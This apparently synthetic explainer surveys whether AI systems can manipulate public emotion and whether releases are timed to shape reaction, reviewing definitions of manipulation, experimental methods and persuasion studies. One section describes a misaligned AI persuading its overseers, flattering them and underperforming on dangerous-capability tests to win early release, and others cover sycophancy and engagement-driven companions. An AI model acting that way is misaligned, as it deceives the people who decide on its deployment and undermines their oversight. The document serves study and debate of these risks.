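# Can AI systems manipulate public emotion and time their releases to shape reaction?

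## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is an AI system that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments set up after a summit in 2023, says that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Companies have built the models into general assistants, mental-health tools and apps that offer friendship or romance. A system that talks with so many people about their health, money and politics might affect what they believe and how they feel. These companies also choose when to release a new model and what to tell the public about it beforehand.

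Asking whether AI systems can manipulate public emotion and time their releases to shape reaction therefore means asking about three claims, on each of which researchers hold rival views:

- An AI system can change what one person believes or feels.
- AI systems can shift the mood of many people at once.
- Someone can time a release so as to steer how the public reacts.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others, because any of them can hold while the other two fail.

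### How the claims come apart

Suppose a chatbot reliably softens the views of anyone who argues with it for ten minutes. National opinion still would not change if hardly anyone wanted to argue with it, or if two rival parties ran equally good chatbots that argued for opposite views. The chatbot's release date may make no difference either. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them.

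Public mood might shift even if no chatbot could persuade anyone. A population's mood cannot change unless some of its members feel differently, but the change in each of them can be tiny. Software that fills a forum with gloomy posts may make each reader slightly gloomier, by too little to detect in any one person, and the combined effect on millions of readers could still show up in a survey. Automated accounts can also make a rare opinion look common. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, worry about this because people tend to conform to the views they see around them. They treat the direct persuasion of millions as a separate danger and identify speed as what is new about it. Opinions usually spread as persuaded people persuade others, and a system already talking with everyone would skip that step.

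A company can time an announcement to try to shape public reaction even if its product can't persuade anyone. For example, a company that sells accounting software can announce a price rise on the evening before a public holiday, when few journalists are at work, and any effect on the reaction would come from the timing.

### Who does the influencing

A person can use AI to influence others, as when a campaign volunteer asks a chatbot for fifty versions of a fundraising email and sends out the most alarming ones. A company can also time the release of an AI product, for example by finishing a voice assistant in May and holding it back until a rival's product has had a bad week in the press. In that case the company is the actor and the assistant is only its product. The remaining possibility is that a model acts unasked. For example, a user might want a plain comparison of two phone contracts,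 but the chatbot keeps favouring one of them, though neither the user nor the company wanted that.

Burtell and Woodside describe a real case in which an AI system influenced someone without being asked to. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine was checking whether LaMDA, a conversational model, used discriminatory language. Over many conversations he came to believe that it was sentient, and he eventually said so in public. Google had not meant the model to convince him of anything, but the case does not show that LaMDA had a plan of its own.

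Real cases often mix the actors. For example, a company might train a companion app to keep conversations going, and the model might end up pleading with users not to log off. In that case the company chose the goal, but the pleading arose in training without anyone choosing it. It helps to ask separately who chose the goal and how the method arose. Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and place influence and manipulation under malicious use. That category fits the volunteer with the emails fairly well. The phone-contract chatbot looks more like a malfunction, and a company choosing its launch date doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories.

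### Persuasion, manipulation, mood and release

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, feels or does by giving reasons or appeals they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. When it works through feelings such as guilt, fear, loneliness or attachment, it is emotional manipulation. A charity that shows a donor an accurate photograph of a flooded village is persuading her, even if the photograph makes her cry. If the charity knowingly uses a photograph of a different flood from ten years earlier, it is manipulating her.

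Simon draws much the same distinction between persuasion and manipulation, but El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field, notes both usages. It also points out that people or AI systems told to change someone's opinion will probably use both fair and unfair means, so an experiment on "AI persuasion" may well have measured some manipulation too.

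Public mood is the distribution of feelings across a population at a given time. Researchers measure it with surveys or estimate it from what people write. If a hundred people all rate their anxiety about AI at 5 out of 10 in January, and by June fifty rate it at 2 and fifty at 8, the average is still 5, but the distribution has changed, and so has the mood. Estimates based on written posts can also mislead, because a flood of automated posts can change the estimate without changing how anyone feels.

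A release makes an AI model, a product or information about either available to the public. A blog post about a model therefore counts as a release, even if nobody outside the company can use the model yet. In a staged release, the company gives access to a few users first and to more users later.

### One message that could fall on either side

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of a digital health assistant that draws on a user's recent purchases and outputs the line "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". Whether this is manipulation depends on which theory of manipulation is used, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

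An influential theory defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The user can read the assistant's sentence and see its purpose, so by this definition the assistant does not seem to be manipulating him. But Klenk asks what has to stay hidden. If the user doesn't know that the software went through his purchases, or that its makers chose shame because it works, then part of the influence was hidden.

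The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes other accounts. One defines manipulation as trickery that leaves the target with a faulty belief, desire or emotion, such as guilt out of proportion to the offence. Whether the message is manipulative then depends on the meal. A man who has just had a heart attack, and who told the assistant to be strict with him, may have good reason to regret his order. For a student eating pizza on a Friday night, shame is absurd. Other philosophers hold that pressure short of coercion is enough for manipulation, because the person applying it attaches a penalty to refusing. Shame is a penalty, so on that account the message is manipulative regardless of the meal.

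An appeal to emotion is not enough to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. Graphic warnings about smoking work on fear, but the encyclopedia notes that they are not obviously manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that sound deliberation takes relevant emotions into account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) identifies the problem more narrowly as emotional framing that sways a judgement by something other than the merits of the argument. Applying that test still requires someone to decide whether regret about a salty dinner belongs to the merits. The definition above has the same weakness, because someone must decide what counts as "getting round their judgement".

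Intent is a further complication, because a person who shames you usually means to, while a model may produce the same sentence only because similar sentences scored well in training. Klenk proposes that manipulation is influence by someone who does not care whether the method reveals reasons to the target. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) does not require intent, and says that its definition may therefore be too wide. Burtell and Woodside do not require intent for AI persuasion either, so Lemoine's case can count. Leaving intent out seems better for studying effects, since researchers can measure an effect without first settling whether a model intends anything.

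The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act can similarly prohibit manipulative techniques even when nobody meant to manipulate, but only if they materially distort behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban does not cover emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate. One rude remark about dinner would probably be lawful, even if a philosopher classed it as manipulation. This reading rests on guidelines from the European Commission, which describes them as non-binding and says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

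El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, suggests naming the feature that prompts the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. With the health assistant, the features in question are the undisclosed use of purchase records and an emotion too strong for the occasion. People can debate each of these without a finished theory of manipulation.

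### How researchers measure influence

To learn whether a message changed someone's mind, you would need to know what that person would have thought without it. Nobody can observe that, so experimenters compare groups. They randomly assign people to a treated group, which gets the message, or a control group, which does not. With enough people, the two groups will be alike in age, politics and temperament, and any later difference between them comes from the treatment or from chance.

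In an invented example, 50% of the control group and 55% of the treated group support a new bus lane after the experiment. The effect is the difference between the two, 5 percentage points. So about one in twenty treated people supports the bus lane because of the treatment, though the experiment cannot show which ones. This is a net figure, so if the message put a few people off, it must have won over more than one in twenty.

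The same result can sound bigger when reported as a relative change or an odds ratio. In relative terms, support rose by 10%, because 55 is a tenth more than 50. Some papers report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of support in the two groups. Here the odds are 55 to 45 in one group and 50 to 50 in the other, so the ratio is about 1.22.

A gap can also arise by chance. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that 5-point gap is roughly plus or minus 14 points, so the experiment shows almost nothing. With 2,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. Researchers can also mislead themselves by measuring ten things and reporting the one that changed. They can guard against this by preregistering the study, which means recording, before they collect any data, what they will measure and how they will analyse it.

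In many experiments, people give a rating from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. A 5-point shift on such a scale differs from a shift of 5 percentage points, because everyone may have moved a little without anyone changing sides. To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If the standard deviation is 25, a 5-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations, the same as a 0.3-point shift on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5.

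What people report and what they do need separate measures. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study that measured both. In the part on public policy, participants rated their view of a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model, which measured their attitude. The researchers then asked whether they would be willing to sign a petition, which measured their stated intention. Finally, participants could donate part of their bonus payment to a non-profit that campaigned for their side, an action that would cost them money. The non-profit was fictitious, but participants did not know that when they decided.

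The control group in this design read information cards that leaned towards one side, so any effect is what the conversation added to slanted reading. The same conversation could appear to have a larger effect if the control group had read nothing. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguished a model's success, or how well it does something, from its propensity, or how often it does it. They counted how many replies contained tactics such as appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. In one condition they told the model to use such tactics. In another they gave it a hidden goal but no such instruction, and told it not to deceive. Neither condition tests a model that acts entirely on its own initiative, because the researchers gave it a side to argue in both.

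The date of the measurement matters too. Burtell and Woodside, drawing on older research on persuasion, note that a person can seem persuaded at first and show no lasting change in behaviour. Researchers can tell the difference only by questioning people again weeks later.

Releases are much harder to study than conversations. A launch happens once and reaches everybody in the same week, so there is no unexposed control group. Anyone who thinks the date changed the reaction has to estimate how the public would have responded on another date, usually with only other launches as evidence.

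## The main views and the case for each

Writers took sides on these claims long before researchers had measured much, and there are at least five distinct views. Some people expect AI to sway whole populations. Others think mass persuasion will stay hard however well a chatbot argues. A third group worries less about opinions than about feelings, which a product can affect even if nobody set out to persuade anyone. A fourth suspects that AI companies time their launches and warnings for effect, and a fifth fears that a capable enough system might one day manage how the public reacts to it.

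### AI will move whole publics

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stated this view briefly in a post on X on 25 October 2023. He predicted that AI would surpass humans at persuading people long before it surpassed them in general intelligence, and said that this might have strange results. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reprints the post next to one from October 2026, in which Elon Musk predicts that super-persuasive machines will win over a great many people at once, perhaps including Musk himself.

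Altman gave no argument in the post, but the AI researcher Beth Barnes had already made one in *Risks from AI persuasion*, a GPT-3-era essay that draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas. Barnes first concedes that short encounters barely change anyone's politics. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017, and the measurable effects of propaganda she found were only around one or two points of vote share. She suspects evolution is partly responsible, since our ancestors had good reason to avoid being easy to manipulate.

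Friends and spouses probably influence people far more than campaign leaflets do, though Barnes admits that good data on this are hard to get. They give people hours of personal attention, and campaigns can't afford that much human time for every voter. An AI companion, tutor or assistant could give it to millions of people, so Barnes compares its possible influence to that of a charismatic and opinionated spouse.

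Barnes also argues that persuasion is easier to train than long-range planning, because machine-learning systems improve most easily at tasks where each attempt is short and someone can score it quickly. A conversation takes minutes, and afterwards you can ask the person what they think. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats. Nobody could collect 30 million scored attempts at running a company for a year. A system might therefore become very good at persuasion while still poor at long-range planning, which is roughly what Altman forecast. However, Barnes cautions that what people say straight after a chat may not be what they really believe, and that their opinion may not last.

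Barnes also says what would count as success, and puts odds on it:

- **A highly competent persuader.** You tell someone that an AI may lie to them, and let them talk to it for as long as they like. About half the time, they come away trusting it above their other sources of information for at least the next few days. She gives this 15%.
- **A companion.** After some months, about half of users have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as much as a charismatic partner would. Whoever controls the companion chooses the opinions. She gives this 30%.
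- **An assistant.** It is so reliable on everyday matters that about half of users trust it over their friends on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news. She gives this 30% as well.

These are the chances that each would become technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. Barnes calls the numbers "very made-up". She rates persuasion as a threat perhaps ten times smaller than AI systems escaping human control, and she warns that past alarms about the decline of public reasoning have mostly been wrong. She fears that persuasive AI would help whichever ideologies spread most aggressively. Such ideologies now lose followers, and parents pass them on imperfectly to their children, but persuasive AI companions could reduce both losses.

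Burtell and Woodside are more concerned with who would hold the power. A political campaign today needs volunteers to knock on doors, but an AI system with personal ties to its users would make nearly all of those volunteers unnecessary. They imagine someone who watches a televised debate and then messages a virtual romantic partner, which asks what the user thought and gently raises doubts about one candidate's competence. This kind of influence would go to whoever had the money, AI expertise and personal data. If governments barred companies from using it, states and criminals might be the ones left with it.

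Their case depends heavily on personalisation, but they offer little evidence for it. They cite a figure that 76% of customers are frustrated when recommendations are not personalised, which is weak evidence about voters' opinions. In the experiments that Simon reviews, tailoring an argument to the listener added little to its effect. This is less of a problem for Barnes's argument, which depends more on time and trust than on tailoring.

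*AI #92*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI, calls it absurd to think that humans are already close to the limit of persuasion. The best human persuaders show the minimum of what is possible. A machine could start by imitating them, then add a vast store of knowledge, close reading of the listener's signals and unlimited time to think. Unlike a human in the middle of a chat, it could also explore many possible continuations of the conversation before choosing its next sentence, much as a chess program explores moves.

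An AI system that combined a gifted canvasser's skill with a leaflet's low price could hold millions of conversations at once and return to the same person every day for a year. There is now fairly good evidence that AI systems have the skill. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems beat expert human persuaders in conversation. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their conclusion in *Import AI 462* that the remaining question is how, where and on whose behalf AI will persuade. He adds that doing nothing about it would also be a choice. It is much less certain that success in individual conversations would extend to persuading a whole public.

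### Mass persuasion will stay hard

Simon accepts the laboratory results but thinks they matter less than people believe. He sees getting people's attention as difficult, and changing a view they already hold as harder. He expects both difficulties to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including good uses such as talking people out of conspiracy theories.

Attention matters a great deal to how many people a chatbot can persuade. In a hypothetical campaign, a chatbot texts 10 million voters and 2% reply, starting 200,000 conversations. If it wins over one in twenty of those who reply, it changes 10,000 minds, or 0.1% of the people it texted. A chatbot twice as persuasive would change 20,000, but the campaign would gain far more by getting more replies.

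The same bottleneck appears in the costs. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. That saving is worthwhile for a campaign manager, but the price of persuasion has not collapsed. Since the text costs next to nothing to produce, most of the money presumably goes on reaching the voter.

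People also choose whom to listen to, often for reasons unrelated to argument. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, use this to explain why generative AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many had predicted. Overcoming Bias' *Yours Is Not A World of Reason* argues more broadly that when the subject is abstract ideas, audiences mostly pick speakers for being impressive, loyal or entertaining. A chatbot with the best argument about monetary policy could therefore still find no audience.

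*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* raises the possibility that language models add almost nothing to existing persuasion, since advertisers, campaigners and propagandists have spent careers refining the same techniques. People on the receiving end can also use AI. In *AI #156 Part 2*, Zvi discusses an employment lawyer whose clients used to get email-length complaints from staff and now get some that run to about 30 pages. His remedy is to have an AI system condense the 30 pages to a paragraph. If AI lengthens everyone's arguments and then shortens them again for the reader, nobody gains much.

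Tadepalli argues that if superhuman persuasion were available to every political campaign and intelligence agency, somebody would have used it by now and the results should be visible. He looks at the American midterm elections of 2026 and at foreign influence operations, and finds no sign of it. He explains the contrast with experimental results by calling the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have volunteered their attention, whereas a canvasser has to get people's attention before they shut the door. Their willingness to take part also suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. The AI can write long, orderly paragraphs, and people trust it by default.

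This seems right about campaign texts and bot accounts, but it hardly answers Barnes's argument, since she also expected short encounters with untrusted strangers to do very little. The companion or assistant she describes doesn't need to win attention, because the user opens the app. If half of the 10 million voters in the invented campaign already talked every day to an assistant that made the same case equally well, it would change 250,000 minds instead of 10,000. Tadepalli's evidence can't rule that out. He considers only the direct messages that the studies test, and leaves aside, for example, an AI that controls a platform's recommendations.

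People's resistance to persuasion may also depend on whether they think they are talking to a person or an AI. In experiments described in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as one or the other. Participants who thought they were talking to a person argued back, which gave them new reasons for their own view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were easier to persuade, because they assumed it could not change its mind and saw little point in trying. This advantage shrank when Tomaino told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, and disappeared when they received a one-way message that they could not answer. So resistance may be weakest in the long conversations that worry Barnes, while an apparent AI would have no such advantage in the adverts and posts that Tadepalli mostly writes about.

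In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) takes a position in between. Linch defines persuasion broadly to include building relationships, capturing attention and shifting emotional states as well as winning arguments. On that definition, Linch's best guess is that current AI falls somewhere between an average person and an average professional. The experiments suggest the upper end of that range or higher, but Linch gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have in the world. Linch is moderately unsure of that weighting.

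### Products shape feelings without a persuader

Both sides of that dispute assume that someone has a message to get across. Another view is that the larger influence comes without a message, from companies training or adjusting chatbots so that people use them more or rate their answers more highly. Warmth, flattery and agreement tend to raise both usage and ratings, so the chatbots come to flatter users and encourage their attachment, though no one at the company decided that they should.

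According to Barnes, developers who train a system on naive customer feedback will tend to get one that tells people what they want to hear and confirms what they already believe. This tendency is usually called sycophancy.

On engagement, Burtell and Woodside point to Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft developed in Asia. Its designers explicitly optimised it for the number of conversational turns in each session. According to an in-house study, it averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for people texting each other. Xiaoice had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Burtell and Woodside also quote a user of Replika, another companion app, who called the chatbot a "wife kind of thing", and a woman who described herself as happily retired from human relationships.

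According to El-Sayed and colleagues, such systems are new in that they can reply and the exchange can continue for a long time. A sentimental film may leave you in tears, but it can't notice them and adjust the next scene. General-purpose assistants have been becoming more like the companions. According to a University of Sydney article, ChatGPT has become chattier, often asks follow-up questions that keep the conversation going, and lets users give it a personality.

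People choose to keep using AI models, so scarce attention doesn't prevent this kind of influence. The effects also don't have to cancel out, as those of rival arguments might. If a company makes its model slightly more flattering, everyone who uses that model gets the change in the same week and in the same direction, so even tiny shifts could add up to a change in public mood.

This argument has a gap, though, because turns per session measure how long people talk, not how they feel afterwards. Somebody may talk to Xiaoice for an hour because it is making her lonelier, or because she was already lonely and it helps. The figure also comes from the company itself. A similar doubt applies to an older worry about recommendation systems, the software that chooses which video or post to show next. Some researchers feared that these systems might make users' tastes more extreme, because extreme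 tastes are easier to predict. Burtell and Woodside report that a Berkeley group found some shifts in preferences among simulated users, but whether this happens in practice remains unclear.

The trust a companion gains as a by-product could also be used deliberately, since someone can pay for access to it. Burtell and Woodside imagine a user asking a virtual partner about dinner and getting a suggestion for a restaurant that paid for the mention. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* raises the same worry about advertising, that control over a model's biases could go to the highest bidder. Zvi reported in *AI #152* that in January 2026 OpenAI was planning adverts for the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT. An advert beside an answer need not change the answer, but it gives the company a reason to want longer conversations.

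### Companies time their releases and warnings

Suspicion of the companies predates most current models. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) urged readers to look for the ideologies behind public statements about AI. It suggested that word choice reveals them, since one camp talks of "safety" and another of "ethics" or "integrity".

A company decides when to release a model and how to describe it, and investors, customers and legislators react to the description as well as to the model. A warning can also serve as an advertisement, because a model that could do great harm must be a powerful one. Critics have called this fear-based marketing. A company with this much control over the message, and this much at stake in the reaction, would be unusual if it never used that control to get a better reaction.

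A launch shortly before an important event is poor evidence that the company timed it deliberately, because AI companies launch products so often that almost any important date will fall shortly after one. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that Anthropic was selling shares to the public for the first time on the day the issue came out, and that it had recently released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2. The same issue also lists new models from OpenAI and Google.

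People who take the warnings at face value reply, reasonably, that a careful company would do the same things. If it found that a new model could break into computer systems, it ought to warn people, give a few testers access first and make everyone else wait. We therefore can't tell from delays, alarming statements and staged releases alone whether a company is being honestly cautious or imitating caution for publicity.

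A company that only wanted attention would avoid expensive forms of caution, so costs might help distinguish real caution from publicity-seeking. Zvi says in *AI #188* that OpenAI had to pull its planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably behave as its makers intended. Withdrawing a flagship product is an unlikely way to seek favourable attention, so this supports the view that OpenAI was acting out of caution. It is limited evidence about other cases, though, and OpenAI still had a cheaper model and several other products to present at the same event.

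Warnings from executives are harder to interpret. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a second essay under the title *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Zvi, in *AI #197*, it sets out what AI legislation should contain and describes steps towards it that Anthropic has already taken alone. Admirers will say that Amodei bound his own company before asking others to accept limits, while cynics will say that a law modelled on what Anthropic already does would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic. Both may be true, and a warning can be sincere and still benefit the company.

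Companies also have less control over timing than people who suspect manipulation assume. When Fable returned after a few weeks' absence, Zvi complained in *AI #175* of a new precedent that models might have to come down on 90 minutes' notice from the government. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was still waiting for an official verdict at the time. Even when a company chooses its release date, it can't control what else is in the news. OpenAI's 6.2 models came out amid so much other news, including upheaval at the chipmaker Nvidia and a reported proof of a famous mathematical conjecture, that *AI #196* described the release as lost. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon before Zvi could get access to it, which he blamed on bad marketing.

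The claim about intent is also separate from the claim about effect. An internal memo might prove that a company picked a Thursday to please investors, but the investors might not have cared which day it was.

### A capable system could manage its own reception

In all the cases so far, a person or a company chose the goal. The remaining view is that an AI system might, without being asked, influence opinion about itself and even the timing of its own release. Barnes treats this as a different problem from the main one in her essay. She writes that if a system seeks power and can plan strategically at a superhuman level, manipulation is just one of its tools.

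The argument starts with a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Almost any long-term goal would be easier to achieve if people trusted the system and kept it running, so it would have a reason to care about its reputation, much as a politician does. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how such a system might persuade people. If it were widely used, it could reach a decision-maker directly and through close allies, constituents and nearly everything the person reads. The truth might not prevail, because people seldom change their minds when the trusted and clever people around them all agree. A second AI arguing the other side might not help either. Nobody knows how well such debates would work, and nobody may have given the second system the job of catching lies.

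Influencing a release takes one more step, but that step may be easier than swaying an election because only a few people decide when to launch a model. They can't ignore the model, since studying it is their job, and much of their evidence comes from tests the model takes. They might release it too early if it performed below its real ability on a test of dangerous skills, or feel pressure to hurry if it did very well at something useful. The scenario *AI 2027* describes an AI system that wins over the people who oversee it.

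None of this would require lying. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that benefits them and show them the evidence. He compares this to the work of a market maker, a trader who buys from people when they want to sell, sells to others later and keeps a small margin, so that everybody gains. A very capable AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the person it is talking to. Binder therefore thinks such a system could be highly persuasive through honest means alone. If he is right, training a system never to deceive would not stop it from gathering support.

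Sceptics can answer that powerful people have always depended on advisers who know more than they do. Some of those advisers exaggerate the importance of their own field or have political biases, and democracies have survived them. The comparison is less reassuring if leaders can't follow the arguments or hear from rival advisers, and have to take everything on trust. The argument the sceptics are answering also assumes that the system has long-term goals of its own, which the ability to persuade people doesn't give it.

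### Where the views conflict

Most of these views can be true together. Simon and Tadepalli could be right about elections, but we would learn nothing from that about loneliness. Someone could share their scepticism and still fear a system that manages its own release, since the system would need to convince only a small committee, not a country.

A modest version of the first view is also compatible with theirs. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan suggest in *Can AI persuade us?* that the main risk may lie in the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content, even if each message is only modestly persuasive. Simon could agree that each message is weak and still dispute that quantity makes up for it, because more posts would compete for the same few hours of reading.

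The main disagreement is over whether enough skill will overcome the bottlenecks. Altman and *AI #92* think it will, while Simon and Tadepalli think it won't. Barnes agrees with the sceptics about brief messages but thinks long relationships could get round the problem. The views also differ on whether to read company behaviour suspiciously or charitably, and on whether a system would ever have aims of its own to promote.

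Evidence on five questions would help to settle these disputes:

- **How strong is conversation?** Everyone who expects AI to move publics needs the effect of one conversation to be large, or else to build up over many. The sceptics can concede a large effect in a single sitting, but an effect that kept growing over months would be a serious problem for them.
- **Does the effect survive outside experiments?** Simon and Tadepalli have staked their case on the answer being "mostly not". A null result from leaflets or bot accounts would support them, but it would not count for much against Barnes. For that, someone would have to study assistants and companions that people already trust.
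- **Can AI systems move feelings, in one person and in a whole population?** The view about emotional by-products needs evidence that users feel different because of the product, and not only that they spend longer with it. Its larger claim also needs the small changes to add up across millions of people.
- **Does the timing of a release matter?** If the same announcement would have met the same reaction a month later, companies that plan their launches around the news are wasting their effort, whatever their motives.
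- **Would an AI system act unasked?** The fear of self-managed releases depends on how often systems flatter their overseers or hide a skill without instructions, and on whether they could keep it up for long enough to change a decision.

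## How far AI systems change minds in conversation

The dispute over mass persuasion depends partly on how much a single conversation can change someone's mind. Two papers from December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, measured this on a large scale. Studies in 2026 had AI systems debate champion debaters, ask people for signatures and money, and argue for conspiracy theories. The effects are mostly larger than those of a campaign advert, though they shrink considerably within months.

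### Voters before three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run before the 2024 American presidential election. In it, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 for Kamala Harris to 100 for Donald Trump and wrote down their reasons. The researchers gave these reasons to a chatbot, which then argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, for about six minutes. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

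Likely Trump voters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Harris, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved less, by about two points. David Rand, a senior author of the paper, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from traditional video adverts.

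Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people, and found larger effects. In Canada, people who heard the case for Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who heard the case for his rival, Pierre Poilievre. The gap for Poilievre was 9.8 points. In Poland, the gaps were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. The American gaps were 3.1 and 2.2 points. Most Americans had spent years forming a view of Trump, which may be why they were harder to persuade.

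These gaps overstate the effect of one conversation, because the chatbots pushed the two groups in opposite directions. Comparing people's answers before and after the conversation gives smaller numbers. Among those who heard the case for each candidate, support rose by 5.0 points for Carney and 2.1 points for Harris.

The American chatbots also made people who already supported the chatbot's candidate slightly more inclined to vote. Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot, and Harris supporters rated theirs 2.4 points higher after talking with the pro-Harris one. Ratings had little room to rise because at least half of the participants had put their likelihood at 100% beforehand.

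### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested which features make a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and used a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Conversation itself made the models more persuasive. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, moved people 2.9 points further in a conversation than with a 200-word written message, and the later GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points further. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. But with nearly 77,000 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues had a good chance of detecting a gap of three points, so the advantage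 of conversation is probably real.

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its later training did. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers treat as equal in size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training, which shapes how a model responds. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

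Information about the listener, such as their age, party and reasons for their view, added only 0.4 points on average. That counts against Burtell and Woodside's expectation that influence would go to whoever had the most money, expertise and personal data. But it is still worrying if someone without any of these can run a persuasive AI system on a laptop.

The researchers then compared eight styles of argument. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks open questions and listens without judging. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

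The extra claims were often wrong. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%, presumably because the model struggled to find that many true supporting facts in nine minutes. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive.

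The researchers estimate that combining the most effective settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

Lin and colleagues tested the importance of facts more directly by forbidding some of their chatbots to use any. In Canada, the ordinary pro-Poilievre chatbot raised his support by 7.2 percentage points, and the one without facts raised it by 2.5. But the ban made no clear difference to how many people said they would vote for Carney or for either Polish candidate. Facts may matter less when people choose between politicians than when they form opinions on policy, because voters also judge politicians' character.

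### Against debaters and canvassers

A chatbot that persuades better than an advert may still persuade less well than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the newer version of the paper that Clark quotes, compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. The control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

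The researchers sought out skilled opponents. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, and the best persuaders won up to £1,000. For the third experiment, the researchers hired professional canvassers at £140 an hour. The canvassers' median experience was about 10,000 conversations.

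| Persuader | Preparation | Shift compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters, coached | About 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI systems | Told to supply information | About 12.9 |

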